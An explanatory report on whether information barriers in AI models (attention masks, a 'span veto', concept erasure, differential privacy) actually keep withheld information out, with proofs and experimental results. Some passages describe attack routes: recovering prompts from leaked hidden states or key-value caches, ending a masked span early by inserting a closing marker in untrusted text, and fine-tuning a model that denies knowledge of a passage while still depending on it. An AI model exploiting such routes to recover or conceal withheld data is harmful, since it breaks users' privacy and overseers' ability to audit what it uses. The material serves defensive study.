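# Do information barriers in AI models stop them from using withheld information?

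## What an information barrier is and what counts as a leak

Language models that produce text from left to right should compute each position using only the words up to that point. But in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, changing a later word changed the numbers computed for earlier ones. The models' attention masks were correct, but Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, traced the fault to a sum over the wrong axis in code that runs when certain optional GPU routines are missing.

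An information barrier is any design choice meant to stop a model's computation or output from depending on a given piece of information. The rule that keeps a language model from seeing later words is one such barrier. Training depends on it, because a model that could see the next word would learn to copy it instead of predicting it. Other barriers serve privacy, fairness or safety. A bank may want a credit model to ignore an applicant's sex, and an AI company may leave virology papers out of the training data so that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Withheld information is the information a barrier is meant to keep out, and a leak is a path by which that information gets through the barrier itself.

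### Where barriers stand

A designer can put a barrier in the input, the computation, the training data, or the weights. An input barrier removes information before the model receives it, for example by deleting a column from a table or blacking out a name. A barrier in the computation lets the information enter the model but is meant to keep some part of the model from reading it. This barrier can be a mask that blocks certain positions from reading others, an architecture with no component that could represent the information, or a bottleneck too narrow to carry it. Data filtering removes documents or tokens on a subject from the training data. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

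Where a barrier is placed determines how close the withheld information stays to the computation it must be kept from. A deleted data column never enters the model. Masked text sits in the same memory as the states it must not influence, so one wrong line of code can let it affect them. Unlearning starts with weights that contain the knowledge, so researchers test whether a little retraining brings it back.

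In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) intervened at two of these points to make language models ignore passages enclosed in a pair of markers. One method was a mask, applied while the model runs, that prevents any position outside the passage from reading a position inside it. The other, which he studied as a possible attack, was to fine-tune models until they answered as if the passage were missing. When a user asked which cancer a patient had, and the diagnosis was between the markers, the masked and fine-tuned models both replied in almost the same words that the document did not specify the type, but their hidden states were very different.

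### How information moves inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates it at every layer. In a pure transformer, the standard design for language models, attention is the only operation that carries information from one token's position to another's. Russinovich's mask relies on this.

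Attention is a weighted lookup. Position i computes a query vector qᵢ, and every position j offers a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. Query and key together give a score, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Position i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. An attention mask is a table of which positions in a sequence can read from which others. For each blocked pair, the program sets the score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. The causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions.

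Masking a position also raises the weights of the others, because the weights must add up to one. If three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The same thing happens when engineers discard stored entries to save memory. According to *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026), the damage from removing several entries is not the sum of the damage from removing each one separately, partly because each removal changes the weights of all the entries that remain.

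A model writes one token at a time. Under a working causal barrier, a new token cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. If later tokens could alter earlier positions, as in Zamba2, the cached entries would no longer match a fresh computation. The cache also matters for privacy because it holds a numerical trace of everything the model has read.

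Some model designs let information travel by routes that an attention mask does not control. Recurrent layers pass a running state from each position to the next, and Kim and colleagues found their fault in a layer of this kind. A mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Routing should not let one token affect another, but it can disturb an exact barrier. In gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Russinovich got bit-for-bit identical results outside the masked passage only when he switched off the routed computation and ran the experts on every token.

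### Present, extractable, used

When people say a model "has" withheld information, they may mean that the information is present in its hidden states, that a reader can extract it from those states, or that the model's output depends on it. They often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Mutual information measures exactly how much information about X is present in Y. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. The mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much learning Y reduces that uncertainty on average. It is zero only if X and Y are independent.

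By this measure, nearly everything that a language model reads stays present in its internal states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed that if no two sentences produce the same vectors in BERT, an early transformer, the vectors hold exactly as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the left-to-right transformers now in general use meet this condition. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, and training by gradient descent preserves this. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at one layer by trying candidate tokens position by position until the states match.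 On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error. They note that an attacker could obtain such states from a leaked key-value cache.

This result does not show that masks fail. The proof assumes that an attention head lets the last position read the token where two prompts differ, and a mask over that token prevents this. But a barrier in the computation has to block every route before the information gets through, because ordinary layers will not discard it afterwards.

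Whether anyone can extract the information depends on who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, and they are useless to anyone who lacks the computing power to break the cipher. Their measure of usable information fixes a class V of permitted readers and asks how much the best of them gains from seeing X:

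I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V is the smallest average prediction loss that any reader in the class V can achieve, either with X or with no input (∅). If V contains every possible function, the measure equals mutual information. If V is limited, the measure is usually smaller, and processing can raise it, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such processing adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A claim that a secret cannot be extracted is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader.

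The usual reader is a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to read a given fact from another model's hidden states. A linear probe, in the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), computes g(Wh + b) from a hidden state h and learns W and b from labelled examples. Pimentel and colleagues show that its result bounds the mutual information on one side only:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

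T is the property, R the hidden state, and H_q the probe's average loss. A good probe raises the lower bound on how much information R contains about T. If the probe does badly, the bound stays low, but there is still no upper bound, because the information may be absent, the probe may be too simple, or it may have had too few examples. Good results also need checking, because a large probe can memorize its training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control that trains the same probe on randomized labels, which it can only memorize, and subtracts that accuracy from the original one.

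*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is absent. This seems to overstate the evidence for text that a model has read without a barrier, given the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. Russinovich's trained models show that a failed probe can also mislead where there is supposed to be a barrier. In his first version of Gemma-3-4B, the output denied any knowledge of the marked passage, yet a linear probe recovered its content with an accuracy of 0.57, where chance was 0.025. He then penalized attention into the passage during training until the probe's accuracy fell to 0.027. An auditor with only the probe would have concluded that the content was gone. But when Russinovich swapped the content for other text of the same length, the trained model's output scores still changed, and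 only the exact mask kept them completely fixed.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these models with 82.79% accuracy, against 82.93% for a comparison model whose training data mixed the tenses. Guessing would have given 50%. Most of the information came from word vectors trained earlier. In a related comparison, accuracy fell from about 82% to 61% when the same kind of model started from random word vectors. Information withheld from one stage of training may therefore still be present in the hidden states because another component supplied it.

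To show that a model uses information, an experimenter has to change the information, or the hidden state that carries it, and watch the output. A common method is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied it to an image model that counts objects and found that probes can miss information that affects the answer and can detect information that doesn't. In the middle layers, probes could only weakly read the count from the image patches that contained objects, but swapping those patches' states flipped the answer. In the last layers, probes read the count from the same patches with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping their states no longer changed the answer.

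*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar gap between what probes can read and what the model uses, in small models that match nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but erasing that signal from the hidden state barely affected accuracy. Masking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 0.967, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014. These models have two layers with one attention head each, and larger models may spread the computation across more components. But *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap in a model with nine billion parameters too. The researchers split the signal read by a truthfulness probe into separate features. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of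 the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

An output that stays the same after an intervention is evidence for a barrier only if the intervention has been shown to be able to change it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested a planned intervention where it should have changed the model's answer, but it changed none of 400 answers. The paper rightly drew no conclusion either way.

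Whether a barrier leaks also depends on what counts as output. A model computes a score for every candidate answer and then often reports only the highest-scoring one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which Z is a random bit and the two candidates score 0 and Z − 2. The model always picks the candidate with score 0, so its answer reveals nothing about Z, but the other score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. A barrier can therefore hide information completely from users who see only answers and still reveal all of it to users who see the scores.

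### Leaks and proxy inference

Proxy inference is working out withheld information from permitted information that is correlated with it. A model can do this even when its barrier has no leak. For example, if a bank removes sex from its loan applications but leaves first names in, a model can guess an applicant's sex from the name.

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, makes the difference exact. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so processing Y cannot add information about X. Let S be the secret, P everything the barrier permits, and O the output. Behind an intact barrier, the model computes O from P alone, perhaps with some independent randomness. Therefore I(S; O) ≤ I(S; P), which means the output contains no more information about the secret than the permitted information does.

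Take a secret bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a barrier that blocks it perfectly. One permitted bit agrees with the secret 90% of the time, whichever value the secret has. Before seeing the permitted bit, an observer has one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the uncertainty is

H(S | P) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

which leaves I(S; P) ≈ 0.53 bits of the secret available. No barrier on the secret itself can reduce that number, because the secret is already fully blocked. Only a change to the permitted bit can, by deleting it or adding noise to it, and then the model also loses whatever legitimate use the bit had. Proxies add up, too. Three permitted bits that each agree with the secret 90% of the time, and err independently, make about 0.86 bits available, and a majority vote among them is right 97% of the time. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) states the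 general rule for documents with hidden passages: on average, revealing one passage cannot increase the uncertainty about the rest, and it reduces it wherever the passages depend on each other.

In the one-bit example, a probe on the hidden states could recover the secret with 90% accuracy. That looks like a breach, but it is no more than the permitted bit gives away by itself. The fair comparison is with the best guess that anyone could make from the permitted information alone, and only accuracy above that level points to a leak. In symbols:

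I(S; O) ≤ I(S; P) + I(S; O | P)

The term I(S; P) measures the room for proxy inference. The term I(S; O | P) measures what the output reveals about the secret to somebody who already knows everything permitted. It is zero if the barrier is intact, but it is also zero, even with a leak, if the permitted information completely determines the secret. In that case, passively collected data cannot show whether there is a leak, no matter how much of it there is. An experimenter can still find out by changing the secret, holding everything permitted fixed, and checking whether anything on the other side of the barrier changes. If nothing ever does, the barrier has the property called noninterference.

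The test requires a list of permitted information, and that list is easy to get wrong. Russinovich's mask hides a passage's content but not its position or its length in tokens. A probe located the passage perfectly even under the exact mask. Length depends on content, so replacing a diagnosis with a longer or shorter one can change what the rest of the model computes. That change counts as a leak only if the designer meant to withhold length too. Where length must stay hidden, Russinovich recommends padding passages to fixed sizes.

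## Proofs that a barrier holds, and the conditions they need

### Confinement and covert channels

Noninterference comes from work on securing shared computers, where customers had to run programs they did not trust. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is to run such a program so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except the customer. Ordinary access control does not solve this problem, because the service is allowed to read the data. Leaks are also harder to notice than malfunctions that produce wrong outputs, because a leak usually leaves no evidence.

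Lampson lists several ways the service could leak the data. It could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or encode a few bits in the amount of its bill. If the system refuses to open a file for reading and writing at the same time, the service can signal a one by holding a file open and a zero by closing it, without writing anything. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can pick up the signal by watching the machine's performance. Lampson called a path of this last kind, which nobody designed to carry information, a covert channel. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code gets a message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the machine's performance.

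Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything the service puts into these channels, for example by agreeing the bill in advance and having the operating system hold the program to a set pace. Where that is too demanding, the customer can settle for a limit on how many bits a covert channel carries. He admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. That difficulty remains, because a proof covers only the channels in its model of the system.

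### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what users see instead of by a list of channels. In their model, users issue commands, each command may change the state of the system, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state. Let w be a sequence of commands, and let p(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group of users G. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees once the system has run w. The group G does not interfere with a second group G′ if

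view(u, w) = view(u, p(w))

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. Nobody in G′ can then tell whether G did anything at all. Suppose, for example, that a file does not exist at the start and that the commands to create, change or delete it do not interfere with u. The system will always tell u that there is no such file, whatever other people have done.

Noninterference is strict enough to rule out some harmless systems. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* describe a system that combines one user's secret message with another user's random bits and sends the result to a third. The third user cannot work out the message, but what that user sees changes when the message changes, so noninterference fails. A failed test therefore proves that the secret affects what a user sees, but not that the user can work out the secret.

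In other respects, the definition requires less than a reader might expect. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out proxy inference, and they modelled only what the system shows its users. According to the notes from Purdue University, the definition also rests on an unstated assumption that the system's initial state contains nothing sensitive. A language model's initial state includes its trained weights. If the model was trained on a patient's published case history, a barrier around the same history in a prompt does not affect what the weights retain.

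Nobody can check the definition by trying every possible sequence of commands. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proves a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that needs only conditions on single steps. Two states look alike to a user if they agree on everything in that user's view. States that look alike must give the user the same outputs. Any action applied to two states that look alike must produce two states that still look alike. An action by somebody who must not interfere with the user must leave that user's view unchanged. If every step meets these conditions, induction on the length of the sequence shows that the system is secure.

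Such proofs can contain mistakes. Rushby argued that an earlier published theorem, about policies that let information pass only through approved intermediaries, was wrong, and he had a computer check his own replacement. But Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, describe many protocols that experts proved secure and other experts then broke. In most of these cases both sides had reasoned correctly, and the weakness was in something the first group's model left out. A proof that covered Zamba2's attention mask but not the code beside it would have missed the fault in Zamba2 for the same reason.

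### The span veto

Russinovich's mask, which he calls the span veto, is a noninterference barrier inside a language model. The span is the passage between the markers. In every layer and every attention head, the veto adds one condition to the causal mask:

i may read j if j ≤ i, unless j is inside the span and i is outside it.

Positions inside the span can still attend to each other and to the text before them, and outside positions can still attend to each other. The condition must apply to every outside position, not only those where the model writes its answer. Otherwise, a position after the span could attend to it in one layer, and an answer position could attend to that later position in the next layer.

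Russinovich's proposition applies when the span's position and length in tokens are fixed and two conditions hold. First, the program must block every channel from span positions to outside positions at every layer. Second, it must be deterministic and batch-invariant, so that a request always produces the same numbers regardless of what other requests the machine is processing. Then replacing the span's content with any other content of the same length leaves every activation outside the span identical to the last bit.

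The proof is an induction like Rushby's, but over layers instead of actions. Take two prompts that differ only inside the span. Before the first layer, the hidden state at each outside position depends only on its token and position, which are the same in both prompts. Now suppose that all outside hidden states agree after some layer. In the next layer, each outside position computes its query from its own state and reads keys and values only from outside positions, so these all agree too. The softmax runs only over outside positions, so scores from the span don't affect the attention weights. The layer's other operations work on each position separately, so the outside states still agree afterwards. By induction, they agree after the last layer, and so do the scores for the next word. Each word the model writes takes up another outside position, so the result extends to the whole answer,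 provided that any random choice of words uses the same random numbers in both runs.

The guarantee covers replacing the hidden passage with another of the same length. It does not cover deleting the passage, because deletion would shift all the later tokens to new positions. The model's answer can therefore differ depending on whether the passage is hidden or deleted.

The assumption about channels raises Lampson's difficulty of listing every channel, but a pure transformer has only one, attention. The assumption about execution can fail because of rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Programs for graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The computed results for the two prompts could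 then differ in their last digits, even though they would be equal in exact arithmetic, and a tester could not easily tell this difference from a small leak.

A proof cannot establish that software meets its assumptions, so Russinovich tested ten models with between 0.5 and 120 billion parameters, using the code that serves them. He replaced the span's content and compared every activation outside the span bit for bit. He added up the attention from outside positions into the span, which had to be exactly zero, and checked that the veto changed nothing in documents without markers. He also asked about eight facts that appeared only inside the span. The models recovered all eight without the veto and none with it. All ten models passed every test.

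The eight questions alone would be weak evidence. A leak that revealed each answer 30% of the time would still reveal none of the eight in about 6% of tests. Comparing activations is much more sensitive, because a single changed bit anywhere outside the span counts as a failure. Only some of the possible contents can be tested this way, but the proof extends the result to the others as long as the software treats them the same way.

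### What gets past the veto

Five of the ten models have recurrent layers, which pass information between positions through a running state as well as through attention. A mask can't block the running state because it isn't computed from a table of pairs. Russinovich therefore evaluates these layers in two passes, so that positions outside the span receive a running state computed as if the span's inputs were absent. With this addition, the recurrent models passed the same tests as the others.

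In gpt-oss-120B, the veto requires running every expert on every token, which loses the computational savings that lead engineers to choose a mixture of experts. In designs where experts select their tokens, the routing itself can carry information from one position to another.

Hidden content can also leak before the model runs. Tokenizers merge common sequences of characters, so the last letters of a hidden passage could merge into one token with the character that follows. A token outside the passage would then depend on the hidden text, and the induction would fail at its first step. Russinovich's parser keeps the markers outside the blocked region and checks the tokenization so that no merge crosses the boundary. Someone who writes the hidden text could also end the span early by putting a closing marker in the middle of it. Russinovich therefore advises operators to neutralize markers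 in untrusted text or to use random ones that outsiders cannot guess.

A shared cache can undo the barrier without any visible sign. If a server first processes a document with the span visible, the keys and values it stores for later positions already reflect the span's contents. Masking the span for the next user does not remove that information from the cache. Russinovich recommends separate caches for groups of users with different permissions.

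The veto does not hide the span's existence, its length if it isn't padded, or any unmarked text that gives the secret away. In a code review test, Russinovich planted a security flaw inside the span of each of 18 files. Under the veto, models still flagged a flaw in 28% to 44% of the files, against 17% for clean versions of the same code. Some warnings only noted that a function seemed incomplete, while others speculated from the function's visible first line and sometimes named the right kind of flaw. The activations outside the span were the same as they would have been for harmless code, so the warnings came from proxy inference rather than a leak.

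Deleting the passage is simpler than the veto and equally effective when one trusted program handles every document before the model does. The veto is meant for documents that human readers must see in full, or that only some users may query in full. Russinovich proposes using it to keep client matters apart in law firms and to isolate untrusted web text, but he has not evaluated it for either use.

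### Erasing a concept from hidden states

A mask has to cover particular tokens, but some withheld information is spread throughout a text. A biography, for example, can reveal its subject's gender through names, pronouns and many smaller word choices. In such cases researchers edit the model's hidden states instead. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which prevents linear predictors (those that compute b + Wx from a hidden state x) from recovering a chosen attribute.

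The method guarantees linear guardedness. This means that, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is one such function. *LEACE* proves that guardedness holds exactly when the hidden states have the same mean in every class of the attribute.

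One half of the proof shows that if the loss is convex and all the classes have the same mean, a linear predictor can do no better than a rule that gives everybody the same answer. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class cannot raise the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean, so it is the same for every class.

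To make the means equal, the method applies the edit

r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean. The matrix A rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all edits of this linear kind that equalize the means, it changes the states least in mean squared distance. On hidden states that BERT computed from short biographies, the edit reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance. Accuracy on the subject's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

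A small example shows that the guarantee does not cover nonlinear readers. Let the secret be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state is a single number x, which is 0 when the secret is 0, and +1 or −1 at random when the secret is 1. Both classes have mean 0, so guardedness already holds and the method returns x unchanged. But the absolute value of x equals the secret. The mutual information between x and the secret is one bit, while the usable information for linear readers with cross-entropy loss is zero. A neural network can compute the absolute value with two standard units, as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), so the model's next layer could recover the secret.

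Even "no linear reader" is too strong a description, because the linear rule "guess 1 if x is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time in this example. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the error rate is not a convex loss. A logistic regression trained on the same data would predict a probability of 50% for every case, so an auditor who relied on it would find nothing.

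*LEACE* does not guarantee protection against nonlinear readers. It conjectures that no practical edit can stop all of them while preserving the rest of the content, unless the designer knows in detail how the data was generated.

Erasure also has limits against linear readers. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the means are equal on the data used to fit the edit but may differ on new data. A linear probe that scores at chance on the fitting data is therefore no evidence of protection, because the method guarantees that result. They also prove that erasing information across a whole population can conflict with erasing it within subgroups. In their example, a hospital shares an image model's hidden states so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, but it wants to withhold whether a patient has a chest tube, which is much more common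 with one diagnosis than with the other.

The conflict follows from a line of algebra. Let Z be the chest tube and W the diagnosis, both 0 or 1. Suppose that among patients with the same diagnosis the mean hidden state does not depend on the tube, and call the two means m₁ and m₀. Then

E[x | Z = 1] − E[x | Z = 0] = β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the difference in how often the diagnosis is positive with and without a tube. Equal means over all patients require the right side to be zero. If tube and diagnosis are associated, β is not zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear signal for the diagnosis remains either. A hospital that keeps the diagnosis readable has to choose between the two kinds of protection.

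After applying the standard method, He and colleagues could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They found the same problem in all four image models tested on photographs of faces, across 85 pairs of attributes. Their variant equalizes the means within each diagnosis, so the diagnosis itself still reveals something about the tube. In terms of proxy inference, the variant treats the diagnosis as permitted information and protects only the information about the tube that the hidden state would add.

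### Differential privacy

Noninterference allows withheld data no influence at all. A model trained on personal records cannot meet that standard for every record, because it would have to ignore all of them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, permits each record some influence and limits how much. Let M be a randomized procedure, such as publishing a noisy count or training a model with added noise. M is ε-differentially private if

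Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set A of possible outputs. With ε = 0, both datasets give exactly the same distribution of outputs, which is noninterference for a randomized system.

With ε = 1 the factor is e, or about 2.72, so no result can be more than about 2.72 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. An observer who starts out thinking the two versions equally likely can become at most 73% sure of either one. An observer who starts out 1% sure of one version can become at most about 2.7% sure of it. Unlike linear guardedness, this limit holds for any observer, regardless of their computing power or what they know about the other records.

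A survey achieves ε = 1 if each respondent reports a secret bit truthfully with 73% probability and falsely otherwise, since 0.731/0.269 ≈ 2.72. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, one reply reveals about 0.16 bits of information about it. A pollster who collects thousands of replies can still estimate how common each answer is by correcting for the known rate of false replies.

The bound applies to one record and one release. Ten releases with ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10, which permits a factor of about 22,000. If the guarantee protects single documents at ε = 1 and the same fact appears in twenty of them, the factor for that fact is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which gives no useful protection. Differential privacy therefore suits a secret in one person's record much better than a subject such as virology that thousands of documents discuss. It also does not limit what anyone can learn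 about a person from other people's data. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study.

The guarantee, like the span veto, depends on the software. The procedure must draw its noise from the distribution the proof assumes, and the observer must not learn anything else that depends on the records, such as the running time.

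### Hidden states that determine the text

For text that no barrier blocks, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, which is nearly the opposite of noninterference. Their proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function h(θ) of the model's weights θ. The operations in a transformer make h real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

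One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, Nikolaou and colleagues set an attention head so that the last position attends to that token. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the exceptional set. The weights that a gradient descent step would move into a measure-zero set also form a measure-zero set, so the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps.

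The theorem requires smooth activation functions and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Deliberately giving two words the same vector could produce a collision, and so could rounding. To test whether collisions occur in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about five billion pairs, and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared some 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

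The same argument explains why a barrier has to be part of the computation to be exact. When two prompts differ only inside a vetoed span, h is zero at every position outside the span, whatever the model's weights. If nothing in the architecture blocks the passage, h is almost surely not zero, however well the model has learned to ignore the passage. In Russinovich's trained imitations of the veto, the output scores were 14 to 23 times less sensitive to the hidden text than in the original models, but never independent of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden states to next-word probabilities, so in principle these probabilities also determine the prompt.

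Sending hidden states instead of text from users' devices to a company's servers offers almost no protection if the server receives the states for every position and knows the model's weights. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers the text one token at a time, so it needs at most one try per vocabulary entry for each token. For ten tokens from the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, that is at most about 1.3 million tries, compared with around 10⁵¹ possible prompts. In practice, the algorithm uses gradients to choose candidates and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. It recovered all 50 test prompts exactly, in about nine minutes per prompt, even though the model's weights had been rounded to four bits.

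Adding a little noise to the states would not help much. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that recovery still succeeds if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens. Their guarantee no longer applies to larger errors, but other attacks might still work. Proving that they fail requires calibrated noise, as in differential privacy.

Recovering the prompt is harder when the system sends only the last hidden state. The theorem implies that this state also identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient recovery method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies inversion from the last layer's states at every position. It also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one text fits the states. A system that relies on this difficulty has a barrier against today's methods,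 but there is no proof that the barrier will last.

The distinction also matters in law. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the records into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning does not extend to the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt. They argue that anyone who stores or transmits those states should have the same legal duties as someone who stores the prompt.

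## Probing image networks for position information

A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition before transformers, seems to have a barrier against position information built into its architecture. Each layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the image. At every place it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. For a row of pixels x and a filter of width three with weights a, b and c, the output at position t is

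y[t] = a·x[t − 1] + b·x[t] + c·x[t + 1]

Each filter applies the same weights at every position, which keeps the number of parameters small. Because the weights are shared, if an object moves five pixels to the right, the filter's responses to it shift with it by the same amount and are otherwise unchanged, a property called translation equivariance. The size of a response therefore doesn't depend on where the object is. Many networks end with global pooling, which replaces each filter's map of responses with its average or maximum and so also discards the response's location in the map.

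Designers usually want image networks to ignore position, since a cat is a cat in any corner of a photograph. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the standard view that these networks discard position. Its example network ends in global max pooling, with the code comment "collapses ALL spatial position". But the network's convolutional layers also pad the borders of the image, and padding can restore position information.

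### How zero padding marks the border

At the edge of an image, part of the filter hangs over the side, and the formula needs pixels that do not exist. Most networks use zeros for them. This zero padding keeps each layer's output the same size as its input. Take a row of seven inputs, all equal to 1, and a filter of width three whose weights are all 1:

- after one layer: 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2
- after two layers: 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5
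- after three layers: 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13

The input is uniform, but after one layer the two end values differ from the rest because each is computed using a padding zero. Each later layer uses the previous layer's values, so the border's effect spreads one position further inward each time. After three layers, each number shows how far its position is from the nearest end.

These sums are symmetrical and cannot distinguish left from right, but a lopsided filter can. With weights 1, 1 and 0, each output is the sum of an input and its left neighbour. After six layers the row is 1, 7, 22, 42, 57, 63, 64, with a different number at every position. If the program instead applies the original filter only where it fits entirely inside the row, it produces five 3s after one layer and three 9s after two, so the values near the border are the same as the rest.

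### Reading position from a frozen network

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in two networks already trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze the weights, collected the outputs of five successive stages and trained a small reader on them, a single convolutional layer with three-by-three filters and no padding of its own. The reader had to produce the same target map for every image, such as a ramp that brightens steadily from left to right, regardless of what the photograph showed.

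On new photographs, the rank correlation between the reader's horizontal map and the true one was .742 with VGG and .933 with ResNet, where 1 means a perfect ordering. A reader trained directly on the pixels, without a network, scored .012. It scored higher on the vertical map, at .131, perhaps because photographs tend to have sky at the top.

The researchers also tested blank images. The horizontal correlation was .751 with VGG and .987 with ResNet on an all-black image, and .873 with VGG and .994 with ResNet on an all-white one. A blank image contains no clue to position, so proxy inference is impossible and everything the reader recovered must have come from a leak in the network.

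Later stages gave better readings, as the worked example would suggest. The correlation was .101 when the reader used only VGG's first stage and .657 when it used only the fifth. Later stages also have more channels (a channel is the map of one filter's responses), which could help the reader, but the fifth stage gave a higher correlation than the fourth with the same number of channels. The reader's filter size also mattered. When the reader used all five stages together, the correlation was .542 with filters of one by one pixel and .828 with filters of seven by seven.

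The network's task also mattered. Islam and colleagues trained versions of VGG to label every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to (semantic segmentation) or to find the most eye-catching region (saliency detection). The reader recovered the horizontal map from these networks with correlations of .982 and .969, respectively. Position helps with both tasks, so training would tend to strengthen the position information in the network.

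In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a small five-layer network with different kinds of padding. The horizontal correlation was .406 with zero padding and .204 with none. Repeating the edge pixel gave .218 and mirroring the image at the border gave .212, hardly more than no padding. Circular padding, which fills each side with pixels from the opposite side, gave .296. The researchers suspect this was higher because opposite edges of a photograph seldom match, so the place where they meet looks like a border.

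Circular padding works better on data that has no edge. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) deals with physics simulations on grids that wrap around. On such a grid, a convolutional layer with circular padding is provably equivariant under every shift if its filter moves one step at a time. If the filter moves two steps at a time, the proof covers only shifts by an even number of steps.

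### Position after global pooling

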